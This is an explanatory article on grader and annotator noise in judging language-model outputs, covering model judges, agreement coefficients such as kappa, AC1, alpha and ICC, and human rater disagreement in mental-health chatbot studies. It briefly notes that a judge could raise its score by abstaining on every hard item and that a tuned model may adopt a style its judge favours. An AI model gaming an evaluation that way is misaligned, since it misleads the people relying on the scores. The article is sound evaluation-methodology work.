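# Grader and annotator noise in judging language model outputs

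## What does a grader measure, and what counts as noise?

To find out how good a language model is, or how often it misbehaves, researchers collect its responses to a set of prompts and score each response. The grader, which assigns the scores, may be a person (an annotator, or human rater) or another language model working from written instructions (a model judge). Each graded item is a prompt with either one response or two responses to compare. Graders make mistakes, and they often give different grades to the same item. When one model scores higher than another, part of the gap may come from the grading.

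A script can check some outputs by comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key or running code against tests. Nobody can write such a key for a travel blog post or for advice on a difficult conversation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called it extremely challenging to devise a rule-based program for open-ended questions. They also found older metrics, which count word overlap with a reference answer, ineffective. Their results show how much a closed-ended test can miss. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small base model, further on about 3,000 conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while its score on open-ended questions, graded by GPT-4, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The GPT-4 score alone doesn't show whether the answers became much better or took on a style that GPT-4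 scores highly.

### Three formats for a grade

The simplest grade is a binary verdict on a criterion, such as whether a response states something as fact about a film that does not exist. Averaging many such verdicts gives a rate. A numerical score, typically from 1 to 10, places a single response on a scale. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many such choices give a win rate.

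Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores scale well, but they may miss a small difference between two good answers, and they are likely to drift more than pairwise choices do when the judge model changes.

A pairwise format also needs a rule about ties, and the rule matters more than it looks. In the same study, pairs of human experts agreed on 81 percent of first-turn comparisons when only clear preferences counted, and on 63 percent when ties counted too. The experts were the same people. With two possible verdicts, random guessing gives 50 percent agreement, and with three it gives 33, so the two figures do not share a baseline. (Statisticians have agreement coefficients that subtract the chance level, each with traps of its own.)

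### What happens inside a model judge

A model judge is an ordinary language model with a judge prompt, which contains the instructions, the criteria or rubric, and the required answer format. The default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues is still a typical example. It begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also includes an instruction not to let the order, length or names of the answers influence the verdict. The user's question and the two answers follow, with markers showing where each begins and ends. For tasks such as mathematics, the evaluator can add a reference solution.

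The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as a letter in double square brackets, which stands for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. A small program finds the brackets and records the letter. People can still read the explanation, but it isn't counted in the results. Extracting the verdict can also fail. In one of the paper's tests, two of the three judges produced output in the wrong format in 1.2 to 3.8 percent of cases, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with those items.

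A verdict depends on the judge model, the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the parsing rule. It can also depend on chance, because language models usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw.

Model grading spread quickly after the 2023 paper that introduced the 80-question MT-Bench test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, credits that paper with helping to establish model grading at scale, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, mention thousands of related papers. Developers now use model judges to label data and steer training as well as to evaluate finished systems.

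### Random, systematic and differential error

Random error is variation that averages out over repeated gradings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of answers fifty times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. That figure is probably higher than it would be in a typical evaluation, since the pairs were deliberately close in quality. It also includes the effect of any position bias, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials. A judge that consistently favored the first answer would change its verdict whenever the order changed.

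Such a preference is a systematic bias, an error in a consistent direction that remains however often the grading is repeated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct. Its verdicts are perfectly consistent, but every system scores 100 percent whatever its true accuracy.

Differential error is grader error whose rate depends on which system or experimental condition produced the output. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, sent follow-up prompts, and used an automatic scorer to count unsupported claims. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more of them after a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. A reference rater that labelled the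 same responses found a difference of 2.3 points, which chance could explain. The scorer had overstated the difference by 7 points (95 percent interval 1.3 to 12.8), although its overall accuracy had looked excellent in a separate audit. The reference rater was itself a language model, so its estimate could also be wrong, but a second rater from another company's model family gave the same estimate.

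Epidemiologists have used this distinction since the 1950s, because a diagnostic test may err more often in one group of patients than in another. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, applies it to successive versions of AI agents and adds that error can be differential even if the judge treats both versions exactly alike on any given task. If a new version solves harder tasks, and correct solutions to hard tasks are harder to recognise, the judge will miss a larger share of the new version's successes.

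### Reliability is not validity

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between items:

reliability = variance between items / (variance between items + variance of grading error)

If real differences between answers have a variance of 4 and grading error has a variance of 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. A grade is valid if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory from the social sciences to link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

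Judges can be highly consistent but have low validity, as Rodrigues (2026) found when he corrected his own work in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. He studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, one of which had instructions naming the wrong destination. When every agent could read its teammates' messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like an error spreading through the team. But the judge was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also flagged agents that reported the error by writing, in effect, "the booking record has the wrong city". Rodrigues had three judges from three vendors label the saved outputs again. When they counted every mention of a wrong value, they reproduced most of the rise (0.20). When they counted only values that an agent asserted as its own, the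 change was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. No human has yet checked these labels, and all the results come from one experimental set-up. Still, the fault was in the original question, and regrading with it would not have exposed the problem because competent judges gave much the same answer to it.

Evaluations can easily use the same word but measure different things. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that had model judges rate the "fluency" of summaries from one shared benchmark. One used the benchmark's definition, one used its own, and one gave none, and their scales differed too. For this reason, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement, where people have to debate what a concept means as well as how to measure it.

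### Noise that the grader did not cause

Even with a perfect grader, results would still be uncertain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two other sources of noise: data noise, which comes from the particular sample of prompts, and prediction noise, which comes from the graded model giving different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The choice of questions alone gives each count a standard deviation of about √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A lead of two is therefore little evidence that the second model is better, even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question and the grader makes no mistakes.

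Wang splits the total variance of a score into these two parts. With a fallible grader the same identity takes a third term:

total variance = variance between prompts + variance between answers to one prompt + variance between gradings of one answer

The terms require different experiments. Grading a saved answer again isolates the third term, the variation in the grader's scores for the same answer. Generating a new answer and grading it mixes this with the second term, the variation between the model's answers. Many reports of "run-to-run variation" combine the two without saying so. A constant bias appears in none of the terms because it shifts the average without changing the spread. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that a larger set of tasks reduces sampling error but not the judge's systematic distortion.

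Not every disagreement between graders is an error. Two annotators may disagree about whether a reply is too blunt because the criterion can be read two ways, or because people differ about bluntness. Their disagreement is then information about the question, which averaging their votes would discard. When experts in the study by Zheng and colleagues disagreed with GPT-4 and were shown its reasoning, they called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases but were willing to change their own vote in only 34 percent. Many items evidently had more than one defensible verdict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), model judges with the basic prompt made 359 of their 406 errors on the benchmark subset labelled "Ambiguous", where they were 61.8 percent accurate, compared with 98.1 percent on the subset labelled "Nearly Agree". Calling all of these errors presupposes one right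 label per item. Lee and colleagues make that assumption explicit by stating that human disagreement in their method is either absent or already resolved by a fixed protocol. The arithmetic below also depends on it.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose developers change a chatbot. They might train it on new examples (a fine-tune), give it a new standing prompt, or intervene on its internal computations while it runs. Someone then claims that the change has raised an unwanted behaviour, say agreeing with a user's factual mistake, from 10 percent of answers to 20 percent. A model judge does the counting. To see what its counts are worth, compare its verdicts on the first version with reference labels, the labels treated as correct, which may come from experts, a human panel or an executable test. For 1,000 answers with a true rate of 10 percent, the comparison might look like this:

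| | Behaviour present (100 answers) | Behaviour absent (900 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marks it present | 90 true positives | 180 false positives |
| Judge marks it absent | 10 false negatives | 720 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of the answers that really show the behaviour which the judge marks as showing it: 90/100 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of the answers free of the behaviour which the judge marks as free of it: 720/900 = 0.80. Youden's J puts the two together:

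J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags 30 percent of answers at random has a sensitivity of 0.30, a specificity of 0.70 and a J of 0.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain accuracy can favor a judge that never flags anything. The judge in the table is right on 810 of 1,000 answers, or 81 percent. A judge that flagged nothing would be right on 900, but its J would be 0.

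Now for the rate that the judge would report. Flags come from two places, the real cases it catches and the clean answers it wrongly marks. With p for the true rate,

judged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and for the first version of the chatbot

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27

The judge flags 27 percent of answers as bad when the true rate is 10 percent. It is right on about four answers in five, but two thirds of its flags are false because clean answers far outnumber bad ones. In a set of 1,000 answers, it wrongly flags 180 of the 900 clean ones and correctly flags 90 of the 100 bad ones. The overstatement shrinks as the true rate rises. Lee and colleagues show that it disappears when the true rate reaches (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 0.20/0.30 or about 67 percent for this judge. Above that, the judge understates the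 rate.

Calculating how much of the claimed rise to 20 percent would remain under such a judge is a separate step, and the result depends on whether the rates of 0.90 and 0.80 hold for both versions. They may not. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The judge's J was 0.38 on answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.09 on answers from another, Gemma 3 12B, where the interval included zero. On mathematics questions, its J was 0.52 and 0.40, a gap that chance could explain. A judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the outputs it grades, and figures measured on one system's answers may not apply to another's.

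## How is agreement between graders measured, and where do the statistics mislead?

Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J require labels that researchers treat as correct. Often there are no such labels, and researchers can only count how often two graders, either two people or a person and a model judge, give the same verdict on the same answers. Statisticians have developed several agreement coefficients based on that count, and for the same set of verdicts these can range from poor to nearly perfect.

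Suppose an annotator and a model judge each read 100 answers and mark whether a certain fault is present:

| | Judge: present | Judge: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: present | 5 | 5 |
| Annotator: absent | 0 | 90 |

The counts come from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who use them in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* to warn against quoting accuracy alone.

### Four numbers from one table

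Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, here (5 + 90)/100 = 0.95. If the annotator's labels count as correct, it is also the judge's accuracy.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that label frequencies alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own label frequencies but assigned its labels at random. If the annotator marks 10 percent of answers as faulty and the judge marks 5 percent, they would both mark an answer as faulty 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the time and both mark it as not faulty 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.86. With observed agreement of 0.95, kappa is (0.95 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86) = 0.64. For a judge that never flags anything, kappa is 0.

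Gwet's AC1 has the same form with a different chance term. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that graders guess on only some of the items, and he took lopsided verdicts as a sign that they guess rarely. With two labels, and p for the share of "present" verdicts among all the verdicts of both graders,

chance agreement in AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is 15/200 = 0.075, which makes the chance term 0.139 and AC1 (0.95 − 0.139)/(1 − 0.139) = 0.94.

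Youden's J is calculated on the assumption that the annotator is correct. The judge catches half the faults and raises no false alarms, so J = 0.50 + 1.00 − 1 = 0.50.

The same judge therefore scores 0.95 on raw agreement, 0.94 on AC1, 0.64 on kappa and 0.50 on J. Raw agreement and AC1 are high mainly because neither grader saw a fault in the 90 clean answers. Kappa measures how much the two graders' "present" marks overlap beyond chance. J is the share of faulty answers the judge flags minus the share of clean answers it flags, so it is the first statistic to check when using the judge to find faults.

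J also depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose only five answers were faulty, and the judge caught all five but wrongly flagged five clean ones. Raw agreement, kappa and AC1 would stay the same, while J would rise from 0.50 to 0.95. As Rao and Callison-Burch point out, a coefficient that treats the two graders symmetrically cannot distinguish a judge that misses faults from one that flags too many.

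### More graders and finer scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of graders who choose among unordered labels. Observed agreement is the share of grader pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared share of each label, with all graders' labels pooled. In the example, this is 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.861, which again gives a coefficient of 0.64. Cohen's kappa keeps each grader's label shares separate, but pooling them makes sense when the graders are interchangeable, as crowd workers are.

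Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two grades of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two grades drawn at random from the whole data set. The researcher chooses a distance that suits the scale, such as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch between unordered labels, or the squared difference between numerical scores. Alpha can also be computed when some grades are missing. For complete binary data, Rao and Callison-Burch show that it exceeds Fleiss' kappa by only (1 − kappa)/(items × graders), which is 0.002 in the example.

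When labels have an order, a near miss should cost less than a wild one. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a cost, usually the squared distance between the two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost / average cost expected by chance)

Suppose an annotator scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One judge swaps the 4 and the 5, and another swaps the 1 and the 5. Each judge matches the annotator on three of the five answers and has an ordinary kappa of 0.50. The average squared distance expected by chance is 4 for both judges, but the observed average is 0.4 for the first and 6.4 for the second. Quadratically weighted kappa is therefore 0.90 for the first and −0.60 for the second.

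For numerical ratings, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), a form of the reliability ratio from the previous section:

ICC for a single grader = V(items) / [V(items) + V(graders) + V(error)]

ICC for the mean of k graders = V(items) / [V(items) + (V(graders) + V(error))/k]

V(graders) is the variance in how severe the graders are on average. Suppose two graders' scores differ by exactly two points on every item, and the variance between items is 4. Their scores have a Pearson correlation of 1, but V(graders) is 2, so the ICC is 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67. A second version of the ICC, for consistency, leaves out V(graders) and gives 1. That version is suitable when the same graders score every system, because severity then cancels out of the comparison. If different graders score different systems, differences in severity can bias the comparison, and the consistency version doesn't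 reflect them.

Whether the ICC describes a single grader or a panel average matters just as much. If the variance between items and the grading variance are both 1, a single grader has an ICC of 0.50 and the mean of four graders has an ICC of 0.80. Quoting 0.80 when only one person grades each answer therefore overstates the reliability of the grades.

| Coefficient | Scale | Graders | Value in the example |
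|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any set of labels | Two, or averaged over pairs | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | Two | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered labels | Two | 0.64 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered labels | Any fixed number per item | 0.64 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a suitable distance | Any number, gaps allowed | 0.64 |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Any number | 0.65 for one grader, 0.78 for the mean of two |
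| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels | Any number | 0.94 |
| Youden's J | Binary labels | One grader against a reference | 0.50 |

### High agreement, low kappa

The previous section described a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. If half the answers in a test set show the behaviour, the judge's kappa against the reference labels is 0.70. If 10 percent show it, kappa is 0.40, and if 1 percent do, kappa is 0.07. The judge's J is 0.70 in all three cases, and its raw agreement falls only from 0.85 to 0.80. Kappa drops because chance agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.79, so raw agreement barely exceeds it. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990.

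Model judges can also agree often and still have a low kappa. For *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models from five companies sort 6,675 prompts from existing security benchmarks by whether each prompt asked for a working program or for an explanation. On the 160 prompts from the RedCode benchmark, all five judges agreed 100 times, and exactly one judge dissented on each of the other 60. Across these 160 prompts, pairs of judges agreed 85 percent of the time on average, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.08.

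RedCode has the same chance agreement as the example, 0.861, because the rarer label makes up 7.5 percent of verdicts in both. But its raw agreement is 85 percent rather than 95, which lowers kappa from 0.64 to below zero. Young and Moody call kappa uninformative on such lopsided sets and report raw agreement instead. That slightly overstates the problem, because judges who assigned the "explanation" label at random to 7.5 percent of prompts would have agreed slightly more often than these five, no two of whom gave that label to the same prompt. RedCode may contain no requests for explanations, in which case the labels are right. But then neither the set nor the 85 percent agreement is evidence that the judges can recognise such a request. That evidence has to come from sets that contain both kinds of prompt, and on three of those kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.91.

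Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) argue for AC1 in *DistressBench*, a test of how models respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. For 2,908 pairs of a reply and a criterion, three clinicians marked whether the reply met the criterion. The table below shows five of the seven groups of criteria. The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the published agreement and kappa. It gives the AC1 that graders would get if they marked criteria as met at the same overall rate but entirely at random.

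| Criteria | Share met | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 | AC1 of random marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to suitable crisis resources | 0.64 | 0.895 | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.15 |
| Offers steps that reduce distress | 0.45 | 0.809 | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.02 |
| Recognises the distress | 0.75 | 0.751 | 0.332 | 0.604 | 0.41 |
| States that it is not a clinician | 0.05 | 0.928 | 0.274 | 0.920 | 0.89 |
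| Avoids moralizing | 0.90 | 0.859 | 0.206 | 0.828 | 0.78 |

Rein and colleagues argue that disclaimers and moralizing were two of the groups where the clinicians agreed most, even though kappa indicated barely any agreement on them. They consider AC1 more faithful than kappa when nearly every reply meets a criterion or nearly every reply fails it. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations in which AC1 also varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

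They also relay the main objection to AC1, from Vach and Gerke, which is that it uses a different model of chance, so it estimates a different quantity and does not repair kappa. They ran a simulation in which annotators ignored the items and marked each label as present 20 percent of the time. A Fleiss-type coefficient came out near zero, as it should, but AC1 came out at about 0.53. With the rarer label at 7.5 percent, as in the example, random marking gives an AC1 of 0.84, so the example's 0.94 is much less impressive than it would be if random marking scored zero.

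AC1 also rises when the list of labels includes some that nobody uses. In another of their examples, three annotators tagged four news sentences with any of 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody used. AC1 was 0.90 over all 31 types and 0.65 over the 11 in use. The Fleiss-type coefficient was 0.23 in both cases.

The objection is strong for the DistressBench disclaimers, where random marking would give an AC1 of 0.89 and the clinicians reached 0.92. Their figures imply that when one clinician found a disclaimer adequate, a second agreed only about three times in ten. The 92.8 percent agreement consists almost entirely of replies in which no clinician found an adequate disclaimer. This high agreement is reassuring for an evaluator who wants an overall pass rate that another clinician would roughly reproduce, but the low kappa is a better guide for one who needs to know which replies contain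 a proper disclaimer. A high AC1 therefore offers little reassurance in safety evaluations, which often look for rare behaviour.

Kappa can also overstate agreement when researchers pool criteria that graders mark as met at different rates. The clinicians' kappa in DistressBench is 0.640 over all criteria together but averages only 0.434 over the seven groups. Two graders who know only that one criterion is met 80 percent of the time and another 5 percent of the time, and who guess at those rates, would have a kappa of zero on each criterion alone. Pooling equal numbers of verdicts on both would raise their kappa to 0.58, because knowing which criterion is rarely met would then count as agreement on the verdicts.

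### Five coefficients that are one

Papers often add correlation coefficients to the list. Pearson's measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, Spearman's does the same for ranks, and Kendall's tau-b compares how often two graders put a pair of items in the same order with how often they reverse it. There are also the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient, both designed for binary labels. Rao and Callison-Burch collect classical results showing that, for binary verdicts, all five are the same number. With TP, FN, FP and TN for the four cells of the table (true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives):

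phi = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TP + FP)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In the example, this is 450/√(10 × 5 × 95 × 90), adjusted only in the order of the factors, or 0.69.

With "present" coded as 1 and "absent" as 0, Pearson's formula reduces to the formula for phi. Spearman's coefficient replaces the scores with ranks. Because there are only two distinct scores, all the zeros share one rank and all the ones share another, so ranking only rescales the data and leaves the correlation unchanged. Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of items. A pair is in the same order when one item is a true positive and the other a true negative, which gives 5 × 90 = 450 pairs. A pair is reversed when one item is a false positive and the other a false negative, which gives none. The difference between these counts is the numerator of phi, and the correction for ties produces the same denominator.

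Five matching correlations on binary verdicts are therefore only one piece of evidence. It is less clear how often researchers mistake them for separate evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on model graders, and those that reported several correlations had computed them on graded scores, where the coefficients do differ.

Kappa has the same numerator as phi, up to a factor of two, but a different denominator. The two are equal when both graders give the positive label equally often, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. In the example, the annotator marks ten answers positive and the judge marks five, so kappa is 0.64 and phi is 0.69. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend using the gap between kappa and phi as a sign that the graders' positive rates differ. It is a weak sign, because the gap here is only 0.05 even though the judge marks half as many answers positive as the annotator,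 and the rates themselves are easier to interpret.

### Ties and abstentions

Many judge prompts allow a third verdict, such as a tie or "cannot assess". Researchers must decide how to handle those items before they compute agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch work through a case in which a human and a judge each label 100 items as "met", "not met" or "cannot assess". Each abstains on 20 items, including 10 on which both abstain.

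| Treatment of abstentions | Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every item on which either grader abstained | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count an abstention as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep "cannot assess" as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Dropping the items on which either grader abstained shows how well the graders agree when both give a verdict. The result applies to the full set only if abstaining is unrelated to difficulty, and the two are usually related. A judge could improve its score by abstaining on every hard item, so the score means little without the share of items it covers.

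Counting abstentions as "not met" measures how well the graders agree on which items earn a "met". It is equivalent to a weighted kappa with no penalty when one grader chooses "not met" and the other chooses "cannot assess". If the evaluator added the third verdict so that the judge could report missing information, this treatment discards those reports.

With three labels, the figure shows how often both graders choose the same one. However, two graders can both choose "cannot assess" for different reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a judge typically abstains because the response lacks evidence, whereas an annotator abstains because the criterion is ambiguous for that item. The five correlations are also no longer equal, since their values now depend on which number the researcher assigns to "cannot assess".

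Ties in pairwise comparisons are similarly ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie when the judge declared one, but also when its preference changed with the order of the answers. A tie could therefore mean that the answers were equally good or that the judge was inconsistent.

### A gap of 37 points

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human labels on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions from Zheng and colleagues, the best judge's label exactly matched the human label at a rate of about 0.85, but no judge's kappa exceeded 0.51. Norman and colleagues write that a judge with 85 percent agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which is one-third when there are three balanced labels, including one for ties.

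But a chance level of one third gives

kappa = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

Correcting for chance would lower agreement from 0.85 to 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 0.71, far above what balanced labels can produce. If two graders use the labels in the same proportions, balanced labels make chance agreement as low as it can be, but Norman and colleagues also write that balance raises it.

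Their definitions offer a likelier explanation. They compute exact match only over items the human did not call a tie. They don't say outright which items they use for kappa, but a three-way chance level makes sense only if ties are included. The 0.85 and the 0.48 would then come from different sets of items.

A kappa of 0.48 with a chance level of one third implies a raw agreement of 0.65. About 20 of the 37 points would then come from putting the ties back in, and about 17 from the correction for chance. Ties could easily cause a 20-point drop. If 23 percent of the human labels are ties and the judge never declares one, an agreement of 0.85 on the other items becomes 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.65 overall. Agreement between the human experts in the study by Zheng and colleagues fell by nearly the same amount when ties counted.

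RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, serves as a check because its human labels contain no ties. Norman and colleagues randomized the order of the answers, so the two labels were about equally common and chance agreement was close to one half. Kappa should then be roughly twice the exact match minus 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, an exact match of 0.943 gives a predicted kappa of 0.886, close to the reported 0.879. When both measures are calculated on the same items, the correction for chance therefore accounts for almost the whole gap between exact match and kappa.

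The mismatch does not affect their ranking of judges by kappa on MT-Bench, because every judge graded the same items. Raw agreement does overstate a judge's performance, but by less than 37 points. On the MT-Bench items without ties, if the two remaining labels are about equally common, an exact match of 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70.

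## How much do human raters disagree, and is their disagreement error?

Researchers usually check a model judge against human labels, but people also disagree with each other. In two studies from 2026, experienced clinicians graded mental-health chatbots, and they agreed very little in one and fairly well in the other.

### Two groups of clinicians

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four language models wrote to invented users with symptoms such as hopelessness or delusions. After spending 90 minutes practising on examples and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response, and scored it from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from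 differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.30 for active listening.

In Jafari and colleagues' breakdown, the psychiatrists disagreed most about hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points, slightly more than for suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), although the paper says they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD, which had the smallest deviation (0.461), is more solid, because chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

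Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, examined VERA-MH, an open-source safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Six clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations, three per conversation, on five dimensions. The possible grades were best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, and not relevant. Clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the most serious fault they found in a dimension set its grade. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same grade in 336 of 450 cases. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm, the widest possible. The form makes such splits likely, because overlooking one item can move a clinician's grade from worst to best.

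Both studies graded how well a chatbot respects its limits as an AI. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Another, more lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96 percent of the responses that the lenient one scored 4. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot that fails to mention its AI status is "suboptimal", so raters do not decide for themselves whether the reminder matters. Clinicians who disagree about this rule can still agree on whether the reminder is there. Their agreement shows that they can apply the rule, but not whether they would have chosen it.

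The psychiatrists' boundary scores had an alpha of −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. The ICC for the same scores is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists did not rank the responses in opposite orders. Alpha can be negative just because some raters grade more severely than others. If one rater gave every response a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be −0.5, because grades for the same response would never match, while two grades drawn from the whole set sometimes would.

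### What separates high agreement from low

Agreement can vary widely even within one set of grades. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, paid 46 contractors to grade documents that search systems had retrieved, from 0 for irrelevant to 4 for a complete answer. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571, while the mean grade of a panel, usually three people, had an ICC of 0.802. When the researchers used each annotator's grades to pick the better of two ranked lists, kappa on the picks was only 0.421. Two automatic metrics had already disagreed on most of these pairs, so a change in one grade could easily reverse a pick. A good ICC for average grades therefore does not guarantee that a comparison between two systems is reliable.

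Several other studies also measured agreement between raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed two large sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators graded the outputs of an AI agent for drug research. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), three of the paper's authors checked 100 generated texts against its rubric. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored model responses. The studies use different agreement coefficients, so small gaps between rows mean little.

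| Task | Raters per item | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health responses, eight 5-point scales | 3 psychiatrists | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 | Jafari and colleagues |
| Preference between chatbot answers (MultiPref) | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.27 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.39 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Outputs of a drug-research agent | 5 | Fleiss' kappa 0.54 | *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* |
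| Relevance of retrieved documents | 3 or more | Alpha 0.57 | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Validity of generated text | 3 authors | Alpha 0.76 | *Sampling More, Getting Less* |
| Chatbot safety in suicide-risk conversations | 3 clinicians | Alpha 0.77 | Bentley and colleagues |
| Scores for model responses | 9 | Mean correlation 0.97 | *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* |

Raters agree least on open questions of preference and clinical quality, and tend to agree more on narrow criteria. But a narrow criterion still needs clear wording. When the five annotators of the drug-research agent judged whether each output stayed within its scope, they each marked between 1 and 13 of 30 outputs below target.

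In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models the same written rules for coding texts from 14 political-science studies. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the people and between people and models. These rules were for classifying political texts, but instructions for grading chatbot answers can be vague in the same way.

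Training probably helps, but its effect is hard to isolate. Bentley and colleagues trained their clinicians and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90, so the feedback did not visibly raise it, though it may have prevented a larger fall. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and may have shared habits that outside clinicians lack. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, cite earlier counselling research in which raters had about 40 hours of training but reached only fair reliability on some dimensions.

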